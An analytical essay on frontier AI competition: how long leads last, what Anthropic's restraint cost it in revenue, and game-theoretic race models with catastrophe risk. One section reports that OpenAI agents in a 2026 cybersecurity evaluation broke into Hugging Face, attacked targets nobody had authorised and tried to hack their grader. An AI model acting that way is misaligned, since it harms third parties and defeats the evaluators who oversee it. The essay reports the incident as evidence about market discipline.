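Dario Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic has to arrange computing power years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. If it buys too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may be unable to pay. He said the company plans around a pessimistic scenario, near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts.

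Losing the lead briefly shouldn't cause that kind of trouble. Anthropic's liquidity and the proceeds of its share sale come to about $228 billion. That would cover its computing commitments until early 2029 with no revenue, assuming equal yearly payments after the first year and no other costs. If customers moved to a rival, the rival would need more computing capacity, and Anthropic might be able to pass on some of its own if its contracts allowed. The greater danger is a long period of weak sales after 2027, when the yearly payments are higher.

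### Whether scale leaves only a few developers

Training a model costs the same however many people use it. Spending $3 billion on training would take a quarter of the revenue of a developer with $12 billion in sales, but all the revenue of one with $3 billion. The larger developer can charge less or spend more on its next model. Korinek and Vipra expect such economies of scale to push the market towards fewer developers. They also discuss vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production, such as chips, models and the products that use them.

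Korinek and Vipra first wrote about concentration in the AI market in September 2023, when GPT-4 was far ahead. Economic Policy, the journal that commissioned their study, summarized it in *AI monopolies*, which warned that the market for the most advanced models could become extremely concentrated. By the time they revised the paper in November 2024, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4. The top two models were so close that users comparing their answers would have preferred the leader's only about 55% of the time. Korinek and Vipra thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models and that the market was close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of identical products undercut each other until no profit is left.

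Menlo Ventures estimates that the two largest suppliers' share of businesses' API spending rose from 58% in 2024 to 86% in September 2026. But the largest supplier was OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2026. Scale may be reducing the number of developers that can compete for first place without determining which of them gets it.

### Learning from customers' data

A developer can use records of what customers ask, where a model fails and which answers people accept to improve its next model. If a better model then attracts more customers, the advantage feeds itself. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, worked out when this loop protects the company with more data. In their model, two companies compete for customers in each period, and a customer values a product as follows:

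**Value to a customer = value without any learning + gain from learning, up to a maximum**

Suppose both companies' products are worth 10 without learning. The established company has learned all it can from its customers, which adds 6. The newcomer has no data yet, but its better methods would add 8 after one period of sales. At first customers value the established product at 16 and the new one at 10, so the newcomer has to charge 6 less. Even if its rival cuts its price to cost, the newcomer can win by selling at a loss of 6 for one period. After that its product is worth 18 and it can earn 2 in every period, so it recovers its loss in three periods, ignoring interest.

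If the newcomer's data could add only 5, its product would never be as good as its rival's, and it would have no reason to pay for customers. The outcome therefore depends on both how much each company already knows and how much more it can learn.

Hagiu and Wright find that when every customer's data improve the product for everyone, a company that wins once keeps winning. This result depends on one company serving all the customers in each period. But many businesses use several AI suppliers, so a developer in second place still gets plenty of data to learn from. Data that improve the product only for the person who supplied them, such as a chatbot's memories, make that person less likely to leave but don't help attract new customers.

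Hagiu and Wright explain in *Is knowledge power?* that an advantage from data lasts only if the data adds a lot of value, keeps its value over time and is hard to replace, and if rivals find it difficult to copy the resulting improvements. A smart thermostat learns its owner's habits quickly, so the first company to sell one soon faced strong competitors. A self-driving car needs far more data, because mishandling a rare event such as a dust storm can kill people.

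A chatbot answering ordinary questions is probably more like the thermostat. An AI agent working alone for hours may be more like the car, since one unusual mistake can ruin the job. But distillation lets rivals copy some improvements without the customers' data. Developers can also create programming tasks and check the answers automatically, which reduces their need for real users. Collecting more data can also put customers off, as Anthropic found when it required businesses to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days.

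OpenAI's consumer audience is evidence against a strong general effect of user numbers on model quality. ChatGPT had more than 150 times as many daily phone users as Claude in December 2025, but Anthropic's models were at or near the front in programming. Data from programmers may have helped Anthropic more than a larger number of ordinary conversations would have. Anthropic's long run of success in coding is consistent with that explanation, but also with the company simply having put more effort into coding.

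*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates markets with data loops of different strengths to find the point at which a market with several competitors tips to a single winner. Applying this to AI would require measuring how much customers' data improve frontier models. Hagiu and Wright conclude in *Data-enabled learning*, a later article on policy, that such effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects, where a product becomes more useful simply because more people use it.

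### Recruitment

Researchers may prefer to work for the leader because it has the best models and the most computing power, or because they expect its shares to rise. The leading American developers can also pay much more than a smaller rival such as DeepSeek. But researchers who leave take their knowledge with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they disagreed with OpenAI's direction, and Anthropic later overtook OpenAI in sales. Amodei says some candidates chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, which suggests that some researchers care about more than which company is ahead.

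### AI that speeds up AI research

AI might strengthen a lead most by taking over part of the research. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that by 2026 Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company introduced Claude Code, and that code per employee had risen eightfold. Anthropic expects a loop in which AI systems create more sophisticated successors, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a more than 60% chance that a model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028.

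Mowshowitz calls this "closing the loop" and reads Anthropic's prospectus as presenting it as necessary to avoid losing to rivals. Rijo reports that Anthropic gave a more specific warning in the November amendment, saying it might "imminently" reach the threshold its safety policy sets for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

A company selling shares benefits if investors believe its research is about to speed up, though it can face lawsuits if its prospectus misleads them. Even if the warning is right, automated research might not put Anthropic ahead. If the other leading developers automate their research at about the same time, each will need automation just to keep up.

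Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, objects that writing code faster is only part of the job. In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, he argues that AI able to do everything a human can will require new ideas as well as better code.

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) tested something closer to having ideas. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 decided which experiments to run and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent carried out the experiments every time. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with the computing power used for experiments. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Eight tasks cover only a small part of AI research, but the result weakens the objection that AI helps only with coding.

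It also matters because experiments need computers as well as people. Speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts become the bottleneck:

**Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time on coding ÷ coding speed-up + share on experiments ÷ experiment speed-up)**

Suppose a project spends half its time on coding and half on waiting for experiments. If coding becomes eight times as fast but experiments don't speed up, the whole project is only 1.8 times as fast. If better-chosen experiments also need 2.3 times less computing and finish that much sooner, the project is 3.6 times as fast. These figures are optimistic, because eight times as much code isn't eight times as much useful work. But they show how choosing experiments better could loosen the limit that computing power places on automated research.

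### Whether a lead of weeks would widen

If one developer is eight weeks ahead of another, and each improvement in their models speeds up research equally at both, the lead stays at eight weeks. The follower reaches every stage eight weeks after the leader, however fast both are moving by then.

If AI research speeds up, a lead of eight weeks becomes a larger lead in capability. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, eight weeks' progress is about two points. If research at both the leading company and its rival became five times as fast, it would be about eleven points. Customers who ignore a two-point difference might well switch for eleven, so the same eight-week lead could become more valuable.

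The lead will grow only if the leader has something that speeds up its research and that the follower won't have when it reaches the same stage. More computing power would do this, because the leader could run more AI researchers and more experiments. Exclusive use of a model would not be enough if the follower soon had an equally good one. Anthropic sells access to Opus 5.5, so other companies can also use the skill that Jaffe and Sherburn measured.

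Unreleased models are more likely to give a company a temporary advantage. Anthropic's staff apparently had a version of Mythos Preview for 15 weeks before a model of that class went on general sale. If it made their research 20% faster, they gained three weeks of extra progress, and if it doubled their speed, they gained 15 weeks. But rivals were also using their own unreleased models, so the lead would have changed only by the difference between the companies' gains.

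Leaks and quick copying help followers. Anthropic reportedly needed only about two weeks to reproduce OpenAI's reasoning method. If research becomes five times as fast, a two-week delay in copying an idea would set a follower back as much as a ten-week delay does now. But the follower's own AI could also help it work out the leader's methods, which might shorten the delay.

Experts disagree about when this will matter. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more, but changed his mind largely because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Later that month, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI research would speed up enough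 to produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for when all work would be automated was 2040.

On Patel's timeline, a lead in 2028 could be much more valuable than a lead today, but today's leader may not hold it. If first place keeps changing hands as often as it has since early 2024, it will change hands about eight more times in the next two years. On Erdil's timeline, it would change hands about fifty times by 2040.

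## What restraint has cost developers so far

Most of the evidence on what restraint costs comes from Anthropic, which has publicly held back more often than its rivals and now has to publish its accounts. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei writes that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He has an interest in saying so, since he believes a reputation for responsible practices attracts staff and sometimes customers.

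Restraint takes four main forms, and each costs a developer something different:

| Form of restraint | What the developer gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | Sales during the delay, and some of its lead | Anthropic's pause on releasing new advanced models, November 2026 |
| Limiting who may use a model | Sales to everyone outside the chosen group | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Refusing customers or uses | Those customers' spending, for as long as the refusal lasts | Chinese-controlled companies, the Pentagon |
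| Slowing development | Some capability in every later model, unless it catches up | Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model |

Developers usually choose when to hold back, and they are more likely to do it when it costs them little. Restraint has therefore probably cost them less so far than it would cost a developer that couldn't choose the moment.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could find security flaws in software by itself. The company gave access to partners in Project Glasswing instead of putting the model on general sale. The partners used it to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries on June 2, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic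 expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

A week after that expansion, Anthropic began selling Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. It has kept the two versions separate since. According to Sacra, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 use the same underlying model, but only customers in trusted cybersecurity and life sciences programs can use Mythos.

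Amodei says Anthropic held Mythos back for four months (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). He is probably counting from late February, when staff apparently first had a version. Other customers waited about two months after the announcement.

The partners seem to have made good use of the time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

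Anthropic's revenue grew quickly throughout. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, gives the figure for May, and the others are Sacra's:

| Period | Run-rate revenue | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 to May 2026 | $9 billion to $47 billion | 39% |
| May to July | $47 billion to $65 billion | 18% |
| July to October | $65 billion to $80 billion | 7% |

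Anthropic grew faster before Fable 5 went on general sale than afterwards. The release didn't necessarily cause the slowdown, since a company can't grow by 39% a month for long, and OpenAI released strong models and cut prices over the summer. But Anthropic evidently didn't need to sell its most capable model to everyone to grow.

Fable 5's later sales give a rough estimate of what the wait cost. In the month Ramp examined, Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of businesses' spending on Anthropic's tokens but only 6% of the tokens, so its tokens cost about twice as much as those of Anthropic's other models. If Mythos Preview had earned the same 11.4% of a $47 billion run rate from February 24 to June 9, it would have brought in about $1.5 billion. Customers who couldn't buy it presumably did much of the same work with other Claude models at half the price. That leaves a net loss of revenue of about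 $0.8 billion, or 5% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year.

This estimate is too high in one respect, because the run rate was well below $47 billion for most of those weeks. It may be too low in another, because a general release in April might have drawn customers away from OpenAI, and some of them would have stayed.

Anthropic also gave up time in first place. Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index was apparently higher than any model on sale in early April, but OpenAI kept the top position until June. By then GPT-5.5 Pro was within a point of Fable 5, and Anthropic had lost nearly all of its lead over OpenAI in general capability by waiting.

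That loss was also easier to bear because Anthropic's Opus models were still at or near the front in coding, and businesses were spending several times as much on AI as a year before. Anthropic was short of computing power too, and a company that is already selling all the computing it has loses little by withholding a model that needs a lot of it. Anthropic would have lost more if it had had spare capacity.

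### Fable 5 and the 30-day rule

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began storing data from customers' use of the model for 30 days. Kitson describes this as a strict legal requirement, but The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* attributes the policy to Anthropic itself. The company wanted the data for safety monitoring and said it would not use them for training. Stored records presumably help it detect attacks spread over many requests that each look harmless. But a law firm or hospital that has promised not to leave its clients' data with suppliers can't easily accept such a rule, however good the model is.

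Kharazian blamed both the rule and the price for Fable 5's weak sales. Fable 5 had 6% of Anthropic's tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol, at about half the price, had 25% of OpenAI's. If halving Fable 5's price had doubled its use, its share would have risen to about 11%, and price would explain only about a quarter of the difference between the two shares. The assumed doubling is close to what Demirer and colleagues estimated for price cuts by companies that host models.

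The estimate is uncertain because customers respond differently when choosing between hosts of one model than when choosing between models. The data rule also does not explain all of the remaining difference. Anthropic's customers had cheaper Opus models that were good enough for most of their work, Fable 5's safeguards blocked some requests, and the US government had Fable 5 withdrawn in June. Isolating the rule's effect would require data on customers who paid the same price with and without the rule.

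Anthropic could have absorbed even a large effect. If the rule halved customers' use of Fable 5 and they used other Claude models instead, it cost Anthropic almost 6% of its revenue, or about $1 billion in the third quarter. If they took that work to OpenAI, it cost about $1.9 billion. Both figures depend on Ramp's customers being typical and Fable 5's share staying the same.

Anthropic discusses the problem in its prospectus. Mowshowitz lists it among several possible reasons why growth slowed in the third quarter. His other reasons include that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and that demand may be lower in summer.

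### Customers Anthropic turned away

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, wherever they operate. Amodei said in a public statement in February 2026 that cutting off such firms had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. If he meant $300 million to $500 million, that is 7 to 11% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

Turning away a group of customers gets more expensive as the market grows. Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026 was 13 times what it had been a year earlier, and the excluded companies would probably have spent more too. Some of them still use Claude through resellers, so Anthropic hasn't lost all of that revenue. The ban also makes distillation harder, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason for it as well as the national security reason it cites.

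Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic collected this money, so the figure measures what stricter enforcement could cost it in future.

The actual loss would probably be smaller. Some of these customers would change their behavior to keep their accounts, and others would return under new names. Removing the rest would free computing power at a time when Anthropic is paying extra for short-term capacity. It could sell the freed computing power to other customers or rent less short-term capacity. But an estimate this large also shows that Anthropic has a financial reason not to search too thoroughly for these customers.

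### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. Nolan reports that the company objected to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The refusal put little revenue directly at risk, since Anthropic's Pentagon contract, from July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years. The government's response threatened far more revenue. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That label can deter companies that do business with the military, and perhaps others that want to avoid a political dispute.

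Courts have disagreed about the designation. A federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. In September, a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could badly harm its reputation whatever the outcome, and that customers may ask for extra protections in their contracts.

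Many consumers took Anthropic's side. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time, some users boycotted ChatGPT, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. But Anthropic had also just released Claude Opus 4.6 that month, and Sacra notes that it ran a Super Bowl campaign promising to keep ads out of Claude. The increase in downloads therefore can't all be credited to restraint.

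The dispute had no visible effect on Anthropic's total sales, which rose by 144% between the first and second quarters. Ramp's count of businesses that pay for Claude also kept rising in the spring. But Ramp's customers are disproportionately technology companies, so its data could easily miss defense contractors that stopped using Claude. Total sales also can't show what customers would have ordered without the dispute.

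Investors complained about Anthropic's leadership but kept buying its shares. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information, says some investors thought Amodei wouldn't take advice on threats such as the conflict with the Pentagon. One compared him to a religious leader. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion on February 12, before the dispute came to a head, to $965 billion on May 28. Garfinkle calls demand for shares in the second round relentless. Investors apparently expected Anthropic's growth to outweigh any harm the government could do to its business.

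### Export controls

In summer 2026, the US government kept Anthropic out of part of its market against its will. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, writes that the government pulled Fable 5 in June, soon after its release. The Commerce Department also restricted Anthropic's most advanced models, and 凤凰网 counts these restrictions among the major threats to the company.

A forced absence could be better evidence than a voluntary one, because the developer doesn't pick a convenient time for it. The effect of this one is hard to measure, however. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose by $18 billion between May and July, but the company could still sell its Opus models, which brought in most of its money. The restrictions also came only weeks after Fable 5 went on sale, before many companies could have built anything around it. Withdrawing a model that customers already depended on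 would have done more damage.

Anthropic's growth that summer suggests that a developer's business can survive losing its best model for a while. But that growth doesn't show how many customers chose OpenAI because they couldn't get Fable 5 or didn't trust it to stay available.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

If customers punish carelessness, a developer that holds back should lose less than the race argument assumes. Customers had reason to do so in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In his first essay on pacing, Amodei describes the agents as a swarm that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei runs OpenAI's main competitor, but the incident is well documented.

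OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost business customers overall. Its share of businesses in Ramp's data rose slightly between July and September. Most of the gain came in September, after the independent evaluator METR published an investigation of the break-in. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half in the third quarter.

OpenAI could have lost revenue because of the incident and still grown that much. If the incident cost it 5% of its third-quarter revenue, or about $0.5 billion, revenue would otherwise have grown by 57% instead of 49%, and nobody outside the company could detect the loss. OpenAI had also released GPT-5.6 and cut prices, and the market was expanding. The proportion of Ramp's customers that paid for AI rose from just over 50% in March to nearly 56% in July, according to Kitson.

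Cautious customers also had no obviously safer supplier. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Large companies, which tend to have the strictest security reviews, often use other expense systems and so don't appear in Ramp's figures.

The penalty for a well-publicized safety failure was too small to see in the available data. This weakens the case that customers will discipline careless developers, at least when a failure doesn't harm the customers directly. An incident that exposed customers' data might have brought a much larger penalty.

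### What Anthropic says about slowing down alone

All these cases involve finished models. Slowing development is potentially more expensive, because a developer that falls behind may stay behind for several models.

In September 2023, when investors valued Anthropic at around $4 billion, the company pledged to halt development if its safety procedures fell behind. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, describes how Anthropic replaced this pledge in February 2026 with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. Anthropic was worth about a hundred times as much by then, so a pause would have put far more money at risk.

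In September 2026, Amodei divided his plan for slowing down into steps Anthropic would take alone and steps that needed others. On its own, Anthropic committed only to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Limiting the pace of progress would require developers to coordinate, and some of that coordination would need government support. Karpf notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably, which cost them nothing because nobody had to slow down yet.

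According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic told investors much the same in October. He also thinks that, in the filing, the company plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to do that, just as a chief executive writing about safety has a reason to emphasize those costs.

The prospectus does leave room for restraint with individual models. Sharma (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that Anthropic may delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model after assessing it. Under its safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems already create similar risks, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

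Shareholders would find it hard to overrule such a decision. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, and the Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. Shareholders who want more restraint also have little power. Sharma explains that outside investors can sue to enforce the Trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year.

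### The delay of November 2026

Five weeks after filing its prospectus, Anthropic went further than Mowshowitz had expected from the filing. It delayed pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that the company wanted the time to improve security. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

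*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, which came as people concerned about AI safety were increasingly criticizing it. Investors may have thought that a six-week delay hardly mattered, or taken the pause as a sign that Anthropic was holding back something impressive. They may also have liked the prospect of laws that would slow its rivals. But the shares had been trading for only a few weeks, and they may have risen for unrelated reasons.

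At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks of progress amounts to about 1.6 points, which is less than the error in the scores, which can be three points or more. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 on November 9, so it had a new model to sell during the delay. Any computers it had set aside for pre-training could meanwhile serve customers or run other experiments. Any loss of revenue should appear only in 2027, when the next model arrives later than it otherwise would have.

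Sharma suggests that boards should work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Anthropic, for example, took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter. If a 90-day delay led customers to cut their spending by a fifth, Anthropic would lose $3.4 billion in revenue. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion of liquidity, more than forty times that amount, and it has since raised more by selling shares. Its computing commitments over the following 90 days come to about $17 billion, roughly a quarter's revenue, and it would have to pay most of that whether or not it launched anything.

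Anthropic could afford a three-month delay. Repeated delays with every model would be much harder to afford, because the company's commitments after 2027 are based on continued sales growth.

Amodei still rejects a full stop as neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop, though, if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. He wants legislation to limit how fast AI can improve itself and to pace frontier development as a whole. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development. If OpenAI does slow down, Anthropic will lose less commercially by delaying than it would if it delayed alone.

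No leading developer has yet slowed its development alone for long. Anthropic held back an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, but it had hardly any customers to lose then. It held Mythos back for about four months while selling other frontier models and developing new ones. A real test of what restraint costs would require a leading developer to fall behind long enough for its rivals to release several better models. Anthropic's signed contracts at the end of September covered about two and a half months of sales, so in a year-long slowdown, most of its revenue would come from customers who were free to leave.

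## How short leads change the value of racing

Delaying a release for extra tests risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The larger and longer-lasting that loss would be, the stronger the reason to race. Formal models of AI races use very different assumptions about the loss, so they predict different amounts of restraint.

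### When one winner takes everything

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

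A team that builds a working AI gets 1, and the others get 1 − e. The paper calls e "enmity", but it can also stand for how much more the winner earns than the losers. A team that cuts its safety a little is more likely to win, which matters more when e is large, but its victory is also more likely to end in disaster. If n teams choose without knowing anybody's capability, even their own, the two effects balance at:

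**Probability of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n)**

The probability is zero if μ is at least e × n. With five teams and μ at 1, the probability is 80% if the losers get nothing, 60% if they get half as much as the winner, and zero if they get four-fifths as much. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this model to study what happens if developers agree in advance to share the prize.

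Short leads could have the same effect as sharing the prize, because winning is worth little more than losing if the losers can build something equally good a few weeks later. But in the same model, shorter leads also reduce safety when the teams know each other's capabilities. The leader's level of safety then equals its lead in capability divided by e. If losers get nothing, a leader with a lead of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 50%, but with a lead of 0.1 it chooses only 10%, because a close rival could overtake it by cutting a few precautions.

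In the formula, safety doesn't change if the lead and the extra reward for winning both halve. Short leads therefore make this race safer only if the extra reward shrinks faster than the leads do. Anthropic and OpenAI had the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, and with a lead of zero the formula gives no safety unless winning brings no extra reward. This extreme result depends on there being only one race and one prize.

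*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written entirely by OpenAI employees, argues without mathematics that a race to the bottom on safety is less likely if being first brings little advantage, because speed is then worth less. It also argues that close competition makes cooperation harder, because each company gains more by not cooperating. The paper adds that AI development may be a race with no end, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead.

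### When sales come first and the prize later

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with both ordinary sales and a final prize. In each round, two developers divide a market in proportion to their speed. The first to complete the last round wins the prize, or they split it equally if they tie. A developer that skips safety precautions is faster and saves their cost, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. In any round, customers may also find out that it is skipping precautions and refuse its product.

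In the paper's main example, the market is worth 4 a round, precautions cost 1 a round and the prize is 10,000. An unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast. With a 60% chance of a setback and a 10% chance per round of being found out, the paper's formulas give these average payoffs per round:

| | Prize after 100 rounds | Prize after 1 million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 51.0 | 1.005 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 0.8 | 0.840 |
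| Unsafe against a safe rival | 60.9 | 0.870 |
| Both unsafe | 30.8 | 0.795 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the prize is close, but if the prize is very distant, a developer earns more by being safe whatever its rival does.

These formulas depend on the prize divided by the number of rounds, so shrinking the prize has the same effect as adding rounds. In the race of 100 rounds, the dilemma lasts until the prize falls from 10,000 to about 136, roughly a third of the 400 that the market pays out along the way.

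The risk of a setback also matters. In a simulation where developers copy whichever strategy earns most, the prize is close and unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, private and common interests conflict only if the chance of a setback is between about 33% and 78%. Developers tend to choose safety on their own when the chance is higher, and are better off if everyone takes the risk when it is lower. The simulation counts mainly the developers' own benefits, so a society that bears part of the harm would want more caution than these results suggest.

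### When a head start only improves the odds

In a third kind of model, a lead improves a company's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for commercial leadership during a takeoff, the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each month that a company arrives ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of beating that rival by about 1.08. A company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level.

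Changing how much a head start matters changes the whole race:

| Effect of a head start on the odds | Computing power spent on making AI more capable | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Half the main case | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Main case | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Twice the main case | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Halving the effect of a head start slows the race a great deal. Cutting the prize from half of the industry's final value to a quarter has almost the same effect, and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 49%. Gan suggests that a head start might not settle who leads, one reason being that customers can switch to a later model.

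In the extreme case, every company publishes its discoveries immediately and none can get ahead. The companies then slow down as much as under a common rule that set the best pace for all of them, with a takeoff of 69 months and a 6% probability of catastrophe. In practice, copying takes time and companies keep some research private, so part of the incentive to race would remain.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75% probability of catastrophe in a race comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the size of the head start's effect so that the companies would spend half their computing power on research. If the probability of catastrophe is only 25%, competition for the prize explains less of the difference between racing and a common rule. The model also assumes that the companies earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, so it is of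 little use for predicting monthly sales.

### A game between two companies

In a simple example, two companies compete for profits of 100 a month. One delays a release by three months to check its model, and its rival takes an extra 20% of the profits during the delay. The rival then keeps a fraction *r* of that extra share for another 36 months. This fraction measures the stickiness of the customers won during the lead.

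**Cost of delaying alone = 0.2 × 100 × (3 + 36 × r)**

The delay costs 60 if all the customers return at once, 132 if a tenth of them stay with the rival, and 420 if half of them stay.

Checking has benefits as well. Suppose it is worth 100 to the company that does it, because it prevents accidents that would cost the company money. It is worth another 100 to the rival, which would also suffer if an accident led to a public backlash. If both companies check, no customers move. Compared with what it would earn if neither company checked, company A gets:

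| | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both check | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Only A checks | 40 | −32 | −320 |
| Only B checks | 160 | 232 | 520 |
| Neither checks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If all the customers return, A does better by checking its model whether B checks (200 instead of 160) or not (40 instead of 0), so there is no dilemma. But if a tenth of them stay with the rival, A does better by releasing its model unchecked, whether or not B checks. B reasons the same way, so each ends up with 0 when both could have had 200 by checking.

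The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma once delaying alone costs the company more than the 100 that checking is worth to it. That happens when *r* is above about 5.6%, which is a low threshold. At that level, the company loses as much as it would if all the lost customers came back two months after the delay ended. Customers with low switching costs might return sooner, but a bank that has rebuilt an agent around the rival's model probably won't.

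Other assumptions can change the threshold substantially. If the rival takes only an extra 5% of the profits, there is no dilemma until *r* exceeds 47%. If checking is worth only 50 to the company that does it, there is a dilemma even when every customer returns immediately. The second case is plausible, since OpenAI lost no visible business after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Short leads don't remove the dilemma if companies bear too little of the cost of their own accidents.

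### When checking works only if both do it

An accident at either company might ruin both. In that case, checking protects neither company unless both do it. Both still get 200 if both check, but if only one checks, the delay reduces its payoff and raises its rival's by the same amount.

With *r* at 0, A now does better by checking if B checks (200 against 60) and by releasing if B releases (0 against −60). Whether to check depends on trust:

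**Check if: probability that the rival checks > cost of delaying alone ÷ 200**

A needs to be more than 30% sure that B will hold back if all of A's customers would return, and more than 66% sure if a tenth would stay away. If half would stay away, no amount of trust is enough. When customers return easily, a company loses less by wrongly trusting a rival and gains less by betraying a rival that trusts it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* lists both among five factors that make cooperation more likely. The other three are trust, a large gain from mutual restraint and a large loss if nobody holds back.

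*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a full model of two competing firms. When the danger is low compared with the profit, a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does. When the danger is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the companies' chief executives, described this second preference in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Hassabis said, "I think so." Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce a pause.

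Fudenberg and Koh's later model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms resume after a pause, so a leader can wait for its rival to catch up and both can then continue at a safe pace. If the rival never slows down, the leader gives up its lead for a short period of safety. In one numerical example, this leaves the leader about 1.5% worse off than if it had kept racing, a small loss but enough to make a profit-maximizing firm race.

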